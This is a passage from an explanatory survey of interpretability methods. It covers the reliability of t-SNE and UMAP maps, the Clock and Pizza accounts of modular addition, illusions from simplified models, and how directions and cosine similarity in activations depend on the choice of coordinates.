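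A large Procrustes distance doesn't always mean the clusters are unstable. If two runs place the same three clusters in a row but with a different one in the middle, no alignment can match the two plots, even though every point has stayed in its cluster.

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) treats stability as a prerequisite for reliability. This fits both results, since instability is a reason to doubt a projection but stability does not prove it faithful. The blog post *Assessing the utility of data visualizations based on dimensionality reduction* recommends comparing several methods that work on different principles. By that standard, t-SNE and UMAP agreeing with each other is weaker evidence than either agreeing with PCA, because t-SNE and UMAP both work from near neighbours.

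### Warnings for single points

A map may be accurate overall but wrong about particular points. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) look for such points by examining how a point's position on the map responds to changes in its data. They keep the existing points fixed, add one data point, and calculate the position for it that minimises the loss. Repeating this for different data points shows where the map is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the data moves the point a long way.

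This explains why a point that moves steadily between two overlapping groups can jump from one island to the other. In a test of t-SNE with two Gaussian clusters, the jump happened between 47% and 48% of the way from one centre to the other. Near the halfway point, the loss has two minima, one in each island, and a slight change in the data switches which one is lower.

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into two warnings:

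- The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its data change moderately. A high score means that the point may not belong as clearly to its cluster as the map suggests.
- The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When that eigenvalue is small, the loss is nearly flat in some direction, so the point can easily slide. High scores scattered all over the map suggest that the perplexity is too low and that some of the small islands are spurious.

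They tested the perturbation score on an image classifier's activations for ordinary photographs and for pictures of textures, which were not among the classes it had learned. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. Within these clusters, a random texture scored higher than a random ordinary photograph about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Computing the exact score takes 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points, but approximations reduce the total to about 40 minutes.

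The method assumes that adding one point hardly changes the rest of the map. In four datasets of 5,000 points, deleting a point changed the map by only 3% to 4% of its overall size. But the assumption fails in an example from Bergam and colleagues, where adding a single point at the mean made two clusters disappear.

*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a linear approximation around each point to estimate how much the map stretches or shrinks the area around it. The method requires the map to be locally smooth, so its estimates are least reliable where Liu and colleagues found jumps.

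### Surrogate data

Another test is to check whether the same pattern appears in data without the claimed structure. A researcher can generate surrogate data that match simple properties of the activations, such as their covariance or smoothness, but are otherwise random, then project each surrogate in the same way and measure the pattern. If the pattern is stronger in the real data than in each of 99 surrogates, the p-value is 0.01.

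For example, points spread evenly round a ring of radius 1 have a variance of ½ along each axis. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance also has two principal components of equal variance, so equal variances are not evidence of a ring. But about 22% of the cloud's points lie within a distance of ½ from the centre, where the ring has none, so the test should check whether the centre is empty.

In the model case, a 2017 study, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham tested whether the rotations in monkey motor cortex were a by-product of simpler features of the data. They built surrogate datasets that preserved the average activity and its covariance across times, neurons and reaching conditions, and so kept the smoothness over time that can produce phantom oscillations. The equation for rotation still fitted the real recordings better than it fitted the surrogates.

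The result depends on which properties the surrogates preserve. Surrogates that preserved every inner product between points would reproduce every PCA plot exactly, so no pattern could pass the test. Surrogates that preserve too little make the test too easy to pass. For instance, shuffling each coordinate separately destroys all correlations between coordinates, so almost any real activations will look structured by comparison.

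Liu and colleagues describe two tools, EMBEDR and scDEED, that use shuffled data to test whether a map preserves each point's neighbourhood better than chance. When t-SNE tore a rolled-up sheet in two, both tools marked most of the points as unreliable, but neither located the tear, as the perturbation score did.

### Loops in the full space

Persistent homology can test for a loop without projecting the data, because it uses only the distances between points in the full space. It joins every pair of points closer than a chosen distance and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all joined. As the chosen distance increases, loops form and later fill in. A loop that lasts over a wide range of distances is evidence of a real hole in the data.

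Twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, like an idealised circle of months, form a loop at a distance of 0.52, when each point joins its neighbours. The loop fills in at 1.73, when points four places apart join to make triangles that span the circle. For the ring of 100 points, persistent homology would find a loop in the data but none in the cut map, even though the map's neighbour scores are nearly perfect. Meneses and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that, during training, minimises the difference between the persistence results for the data and for the projection.

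The method is sensitive to sampling and outliers. If three consecutive months are missing, the gap closes only at a distance of 1.73, the same distance at which the loop fills in, so the method finds no loop. A single stray point at the centre is at a distance of 1 from every month, so the loop fills in at 1 instead of 1.73.

High-dimensional noise is a bigger problem. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 in each of 4,096 coordinates adds about 100 to every squared distance. Adding a constant doesn't affect t-SNE, but it does affect persistent homology. The loop would last only from about 10.01 to 10.15, and it might not appear at all because the added amount varies by about 2 between pairs. Running PCA first removes much of the noise, but the result then depends on a projection again.

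### Some neighbourhoods cannot fit on a page

Suppose a point has six neighbours, and no two of them are neighbours of each other. A faithful map would have to place all six within a distance r of the point but more than r from one another. The lines from the point to any two of them would be more than 60 degrees apart, so only five can fit on a flat page. In 4,096 dimensions, a point can have thousands of such neighbours.

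Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that this kind of problem affects almost all possible inputs. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. In the strict version of their definition, a map is faithful if every linked pair of points is closer than some distance r and every unlinked pair is at least r apart. For n points, at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of all possible graphs can be mapped faithfully only in a Euclidean space with a doubling dimension of at least n/15 − 1/4. Doubling dimension depends on how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball, and it equals 3 for a flat page. The theorem therefore rules out faithful flat maps for almost all graphs with 49 or more points.

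"Almost all" refers to possible graphs, though, not real datasets. A typical possible graph links about half of all pairs of points, while maps of activations usually start from at most a few dozen neighbours per point. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension grows much more slowly for these graphs, but two dimensions are still too few for large ones.

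Their argument can be adapted to show that nearly all graphs of 20,000 points with 16 neighbours each have no faithful map on a flat page. A faithful map must place linked points within some distance r of each other and unlinked points at least r apart. In nearly all of these graphs, a chain of at most 15 links connects any two points, so the whole map must fit in a disc of radius 15r around any one point. Each graph also contains a set of at least 1,176 points with no links among them. These must all be at least r apart, but the disc has room for at most 961 points with that spacing.

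The required dimension also grows more slowly, with the logarithm of n, if some unlinked points are allowed to be closer together than some linked ones. Real activations don't form random graphs. If they lie on a gently curved sheet, for example, a flat map may preserve their neighbours well. Snoeck and colleagues leave open which kinds of data fit in a few dimensions, and what share of neighbourhoods a map can preserve when it can't preserve all of them. Their results concern individual neighbours, so they don't contradict the proofs that t-SNE can separate well-defined clusters.

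### Faithful pictures and what the network uses

Most of these tests compare a map with the distances between activations, but a single large component can dominate those distances. A map that reproduces that component could then score well on stress and trustworthiness while leaving out almost everything the network represents about the text. Removing the component or standardising the coordinates before the test can change which map scores best.

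A faithful projection can still show a structure that the network doesn't use for the task in question. An accurate projection of Llama's month circle could pass the tests for neighbours, stability and loops, even though Feucht and colleagues found that the model doesn't count around the circle.

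## Whether a shape reveals the algorithm

Llama's month circle is accurate but suggests the wrong computation. It is hard to tell how common such cases are in language models, because nobody can list all the steps behind an answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether a shape reveals the algorithm in small networks trained to do modular addition. This task has so few possible inputs that they can check every one, but they still disagree about the result.

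### Numbers on a circle

To add two numbers modulo p is to take the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and computes a score called a logit for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit. Most of the experiments use p = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs.

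The network has a learned vector for each number, called its embedding. These vectors start out random, but after training they often lie on circles. In the plane of one circle, the embedding of a is

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The frequency k is how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... winds round the circle before returning to its start. Networks usually have several circles with different frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies that report it.

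The circular arrangement is not universal, though. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers that solved the task perfectly. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional Lissajous-like curve.

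### Adding angles or adding vectors

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer might use its circles. Their evidence suggested that it added the angles of the two numbers, using the standard identities:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other. A transformer can do this in its attention step, which multiplies each token's vector by a weight that depends on other tokens.

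Zhong and colleagues then trained a transformer with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Its attention step can add the embeddings but not multiply them. The network still solved the task and still had circles. They proposed that it used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two embeddings:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

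The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of that line is half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum share the line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. ReLU neurons can do this because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which doubles the half-angle.

The two algorithms give answer c these logits:

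Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

On a 12-hour clock face, the hours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1. The Pizza takes the midpoint, (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubles the angle to get 30. 0 and 1 also add to 1, and their midpoint is also at 15 degrees, but it is 0.97 from the centre instead of 0.26. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for both pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.26 for the first and 0.97 for the second.

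The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

### Evidence for two algorithms

In one of several comparisons of the two networks, Zhong and colleagues used gradients to measure how small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the output. If a network adds the embeddings before it does anything else, the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on the output. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The cosine between the gradients for a and b averaged 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the network with learned attention.

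"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b, as the Pizza formula says it should. Its measure, distance irrelevance, is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference and close to 1 if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the model with constant attention and 0.85 for the model with learned attention.

Finally, they intervened by keeping one circle in the embeddings and discarding everything else. With constant attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, where the numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, while with learned attention it didn't depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of the constant-attention network, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Because the formulas differ by only one factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance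 even in a network that implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly, so the 75% doesn't measure how much of the network's computation follows the Clock algorithm.

The constant-attention network compensates for the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The learned-attention network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

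Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with different mixes of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the measurements changed abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and in wider networks this happened at a higher share. One very wide network with fully learned attention still met their definition of a Pizza.

These results seemed to show that two networks could have the same accuracy and the same circles but different algorithms. They also counted against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms. If the hypothesis is false even for modular addition, explaining one network may help little in explaining another.

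### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both networks add vectors. They examined the first layer of neurons after the attention step, where a Clock and a Pizza should differ. Several earlier studies had found that each neuron there has one frequency and, before the ReLU, computes approximately

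N(a,b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that shift the two waves. If the phases are equal, this expands to:

N(a,b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of E(a) + E(b), the vector addition used in the Pizza algorithm. They are the same for every neuron with that frequency, and only the weights cos φ and sin φ differ. So the joint activity of these neurons has only two dimensions, however many there are, and the 3,481 inputs are spread over a disc.

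If the two phases vary independently, the neurons carry cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb as four separate numbers. Each input is then a point on one circle paired with a point on another, so together the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A pure Clock would instead put all pairs with the same sum at the same point, so the inputs would form a single circle.

To find out which shape occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded each neuron's response to all 3,481 inputs, used a Fourier transform to find its frequency, and analysed neurons with the same frequency together. They included a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the first two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and the plot showed the same disc. The torus appeared only in networks without attention that received the two embeddings concatenated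 instead of added. In those networks, four components each explained about 25% of the variance.

To check the shapes without a plot, the team used persistent homology to count their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. They trained 100 networks of each type at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both types of attention mostly produced discs, while concatenation produced tori. In hundreds of one-layer networks, the phases for a and b were also usually close to equal under both types of attention, but much less so with concatenation. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

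### From the disc to the answer

A disc of vector sums is not yet an answer, because the network still has to double the angle. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this step for networks that add the embeddings. Their theory uses neurons that square their input:

[cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)]² = 2cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

Squaring turns the half-angle into the full angle and doubles the phase. The trained networks had 512 ReLU neurons and used p = 23. Each neuron's weights to the possible answers followed the matching wave, cos(wc + 2φ).

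Multiplying the two expressions gives a useful term and several others that depend on φ. The phases were spread evenly round the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel when the network sums over its neurons. On average, this leaves

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos w(a+b−c)

This is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. No single neuron gives a reliable answer, and He and colleagues compare the sum to a majority vote.

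The result is still imperfect. The expression can be rewritten as half of

cos w(a+b−c) + ½cos w(2a−c) + ½cos w(2b−c)

Adding up all the frequencies gives a peak at the correct answer, c = a + b, and two peaks half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. The network answers correctly because the peak at a + b is the highest. A plot of the embeddings would show the circles but not the doubling or the two lower peaks.

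### What remains disputed

Because of the disc, the best-known example of two algorithms producing the same picture no longer holds, but the two types of network are not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the earlier measures for every combination of a, b and c. On average, gradient similarity still differed strongly between networks with constant attention and those with learned attention, although neither measure could classify every network correctly.

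They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks carry another wave that depends on a + b, as a Clock would supply. They interpret it as a sign that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and does a little of the computation that later layers usually do. This wave may matter even though two components hold over 99% of the variance, since a network can rely on a direction with very little variance. Removing the wave and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this more directly.

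The argument from equal phases to a disc also assumes that each neuron has a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a one-neuron network does not always produce a single-frequency neuron. One-neuron networks are very unusual, and single-frequency neurons are common in wider networks, but the assumption has to be checked for each type of network. The argument doesn't cover networks with non-circular embeddings.

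Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes Clocks and Pizzas as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies singles out one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

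At this level, Clocks, Pizzas and networks with concatenated inputs all use the same algorithm, just as a search procedure is the same whether it stores its data in a queue or a linked list. At the level of the two logit formulas, a Clock and a Pizza use different algorithms, and removing a circle causes them to make different mistakes. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm therefore needs to specify the level.

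*Attacking the Representation Manifold* predicted that disturbing the frequencies such networks use would be the most efficient way to fool them, and experiments confirmed it. This result supports an account of this kind, but it doesn't favour the Clock or the Pizza, because both can use the same frequencies.

The original lesson still holds in a weaker form. Circular embeddings alone don't determine what the network does next, since they can lead to a disc in the next layer if the network adds them or a torus if it concatenates them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues learned more by examining where the network combines the two numbers and deriving the shape each computation would produce there.

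Small networks can also be a poor guide to large ones. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that take part both in ordinary addition and in questions about weekdays, months and hours. Given the results from small networks, it was natural to expect Llama to add months by going around its month circle instead. Llama was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, the lengths of the weekday, month and hour cycles.

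### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Modular addition is well suited to this kind of study because a researcher can fit a projection to every possible input. For most tasks, the researcher fits the projection to a sample and hopes that it also describes the network's behaviour on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether it does by putting the projection inside the network, so that the network had only the dimensions the projection kept. If those few dimensions contain everything that matters, the network should give the same answers as before.

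They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. The training set had 200,000 sequences, and the test sets, with 20,000 each, differed from it in controlled ways. One repeated familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

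The models had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used it to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head does this kind of search by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens and giving the most weight to the best matches.

Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences and found their main directions with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They projected all keys and queries onto a few of these directions before the model compared them. On familiar patterns, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original model's predictions. On new patterns, the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still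 almost all correct. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster had a similar effect.

Brackets can be arranged in so many ways that nearly every fresh sequence from the training distribution has a new pattern. The results for fresh sequences were almost the same as for the longer new patterns. The test on familiar patterns was unusual, partly because its sequences were all short.

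The team's third simplification, one-hot attention, used no data. It gives all of the attention weight to the best-matching token instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model reproduced the original well on both familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which sometimes gave the most weight to the right bracket but still made errors because of the weight it gave to others. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

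### Why a projection misses what other inputs need

The low-dimensional versions often chose a bracket whose depth was off by two. One of the main directions in the keys and queries separated odd depths from even ones, and the projection kept this distinction better than the exact depth.

Knowing only whether a bracket's depth is odd or even can be enough for simple sequences. After "([]", the next closing bracket must match the round one, at depth 1. The square bracket was at depth 2, so odd and even are enough to tell the two apart. After "([{}]", the next closing bracket must again match the round one, but the curly bracket was at depth 3, which is also odd. A model that knew only odd from even would choose the curly bracket because it is more recent. A test on sequences nested no more than two deep would not reveal this error.

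A projection depends on the data used to fit it. If the columns of U are the directions kept, the projection replaces a vector x with UUᵀx and discards x − UUᵀx. Fitting makes the discarded part small on average over the sample, but it can be large on other inputs. A direction that the network uses only for depths above 10 may hardly vary in a sample with no such depths, and the projection will then drop it. The deeper positions overlapped in Friedman and colleagues' low-dimensional plots, which led them to suggest that this had happened in their models.

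Fitting the projection to more varied data might help with this, though the projection could still drop features that have little variance.

### A test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Here they simplified one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified version matched its prediction more often on Java than on the other languages.

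The gap was largest for tasks that require precise matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. One head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. When the team reduced the head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model matched the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

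They found no clear gap for deeper nesting in Java. In code written by people, the surrounding text often shows which bracket comes next, so the model may not depend on an exact match. They also found no gap in a separate test where models had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. The failures don't always occur, but a good score on familiar inputs doesn't predict where they will. All of these models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole mechanism could make the differences larger.

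### Computing on encrypted numbers

In all these examples, the activations show at least something about the computation. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues consider an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which the activations show nothing useful. This technique, which Craig Gentry extended to arbitrary computations in 2009, allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that only someone with the key can read.

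A simple version works for addition modulo 59. A person can hide a number by adding a random secret to it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. With the secrets 45 and 37, the numbers 20 and 30 become 6 and 8, which add to 14. Someone who knows the secrets can subtract their sum, 82, to get −68, which is equivalent to 50, the correct answer. With a new random secret each time, every stored value is equally likely whatever the original number was. A plot of the stored values would therefore show no circle, disc or torus, and no probe could recover the numbers without the secrets, even though the addition is exact. Unlike this version, Gentry's can also multiply, and addition and multiplication together are enough to build any other calculation.

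The homomorphic encryption example proves that a system can compute systematically with information that has no readable format, but it doesn't suggest that trained networks do so. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and doesn't reward hiding the intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues also note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

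Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which would be surprising if their formats were arbitrary. Lampinen and colleagues see two possible reasons. Efficient computation and learning may favour a small number of formats, in which case the shapes researchers find are a good guide to how networks work. Or the networks may resemble each other mainly in their easiest features, which dominate the comparison, while the harder parts of their computations differ.

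## What "direction", "distance" and "region" assume

Researchers also describe activations in spatial terms without plotting them. They say that a model represents refusal as a direction, that two words are near each other, or that harmful requests occupy a region. "Direction", "near" and "region" each assume mathematical structure that a list of activations doesn't have by itself.

### What each word requires

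An activation's direction depends on the origin from which it is measured. The activations (101, 0) and (100, 1) point almost the same way from zero, with a cosine of 0.99995, but in opposite directions from their average, with a cosine of −1. A phrase such as "the French direction" also assumes additivity, meaning that adding the same vector makes the output more French whatever the text is about.

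"Near" requires a metric, a rule for the distance between any two points. "Angle" requires an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into one number. The usual inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives every coordinate equal weight. "Between" assumes the network treats the points on a line from one activation to another as intermediate cases.

"Region" assumes a boundary at which the network's behaviour changes. The last step of a language model has such boundaries. The model computes a logit for each possible next token, the inner product of the final activation with an output vector for that token. A flat surface therefore separates the activations that give "queen" a higher logit than "king" from those that give it a lower one. But if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, its behaviour changes gradually across this surface.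 When the logit for "queen" goes from 0.1 above that for "king" to 0.1 below it, the chance that the model picks "queen", given that it picks one of the two, falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them intact. The same can be done for the spatial words:

| Word | What it assumes | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
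|---|---|---|
| Direction from one activation to another | Adding the vector has the same effect everywhere | Shifts and all invertible linear maps |
| Between | Points on the connecting line are intermediate cases | Shifts and all invertible linear maps |
| Region | Behaviour changes at the boundary | Shifts and all invertible linear maps |
| Angle between two differences | An inner product | Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
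| Nearer or farther | A metric | Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |

### Readouts do not fix angles

For any invertible matrix A, a linear readout with weights w gives the same result on an activation h as an adjusted readout gives on the transformed activation Ah:

wᵀh = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah)

A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Let A be diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. A⁻ᵀ then divides the first weight of every readout by 10. The activation (1, 1) with weights (1, 1) gives 2, and so does (10, 1) with weights (0.1, 1). But the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98.

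Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the same freedom affects training. If A transforms every token's output vector and A⁻ᵀ transforms every final activation, all the logits stay the same. The training objective depends only on the model's probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over another. The output vectors don't have a fixed origin either, because adding the same vector to all of them shifts every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

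The example also shows that two kinds of vector, which researchers often treat as one, transform differently. A difference between activations, such as a steering vector, changes from v to Av, while a probe's weights change from w to A⁻ᵀw. If both start as (1, 1), they become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. Yao and colleagues found papers that compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine, or add probe weights to activations. Both practices depend on a choice of inner product that the papers seldom state.

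Linear relations are more robust. If the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", it stays parallel under every A. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

### How much of this freedom real networks have

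The nonlinear parts of a real network limit the choice of A. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the next layer can compensate if a neuron is rescaled by a positive number, but mixing neurons before the ReLU generally changes the output. Many transformers also divide the residual stream by its overall size before each attention or MLP step. Stretching one coordinate by 10 would change that size by different factors for different activations, and no fixed matrix could undo this. Rotations preserve both size and angles, so angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary than they would be with linear readouts alone.

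In other parts of the same model, this freedom is complete or nearly complete. An attention head compares tokens by the inner product of a query and a key. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change the output, so the angles between keys within a head are arbitrary. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order, restricts the choice of matrix but doesn't make the angles unique. KeyDiff can still work well, but the angles can't explain why it does.

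Training does produce one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a statistical account of these models is incomplete without the implicit bias of optimisation, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are real, but treat them as a property of one training run until someone finds the same angles in runs with other random seeds.

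### Cosine similarity as a measure of meaning

Many systems rank words, documents or products by cosine similarity and treat a high value as a sign of similar meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied this practice in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, using simple recommender models whose training problem they could solve exactly. These models have a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors.

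One common training objective penalises only large predictions. Stretching a coordinate of every item vector by 10 and shrinking the same coordinate of every user vector by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the objective is unchanged too, as in the example with diag(10, 1). In models with as many dimensions as items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three moderate rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity between items, although the predictions were identical.

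A second objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, which makes the cosines unique. For example, a user coordinate and an item coordinate have a product of 1 whether they are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10, but the sum of their squares is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so training avoids the second. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of meaning.

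*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training is at fault. If training keeps every item vector at length one, the coordinates can't be stretched freely, because stretching one would change the length of some vectors. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because it doesn't change their cosines. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) still have a cosine of 0.98. Some models that match images with text are trained on normalised vectors. Language models' internal activations aren't trained to have meaningful cosines, so the defence doesn't apply to them.

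A cosine can be a poor guide to meaning even when training determines its value. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT's activations understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgments. In other models, a few rogue dimensions can dominate the cosine.

### An inner product based on meaning

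Park and colleagues tried to choose an inner product on principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They require such concepts to be at right angles, and with an assumption about how concepts vary across the vocabulary, this leads to:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the tokens' output vectors. The formula gives the same answer in any coordinates, because if A transforms the output vectors, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and A cancels out of the product. For example, if the covariance was the identity matrix before diag(10, 1) was applied, it is diag(100, 1) afterwards. The inner product of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is then 10 × 10/100 − 1 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles again.

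The principle leaves one number per dimension of the inner product undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience. Under this inner product, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly at right angles in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that near-right angles of this kind "occur practically everywhere", including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Dividing by the covariance spreads the vectors evenly over all dimensions, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The objection also applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extended the approach to more than 900 concepts and represented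 categories as polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons. The right angles are therefore weak evidence for the theory, but the exceptions in LLaMA-2 are better evidence because the related concepts would not be closer together by chance.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularized the term. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

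A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The choice of feature mattered, for example, in a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time about whether a piece was black or white, but 99% of the time about whether it belonged to the player or the opponent.

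Whether a model represents a relation linearly also depends on its training data. In two language models, researchers found linear maps from a subject to its related object when the two often occur together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. They found none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

### From predicting a concept to being the concept

Suppose a linear probe can use a direction in a model's activations to tell whether a text is in French. Concluding that the model represents French as that direction also assumes that later layers use the information, that the same vector works for both reading and changing the concept, that the vector represents nothing else, and that the model doesn't represent French in any other way.

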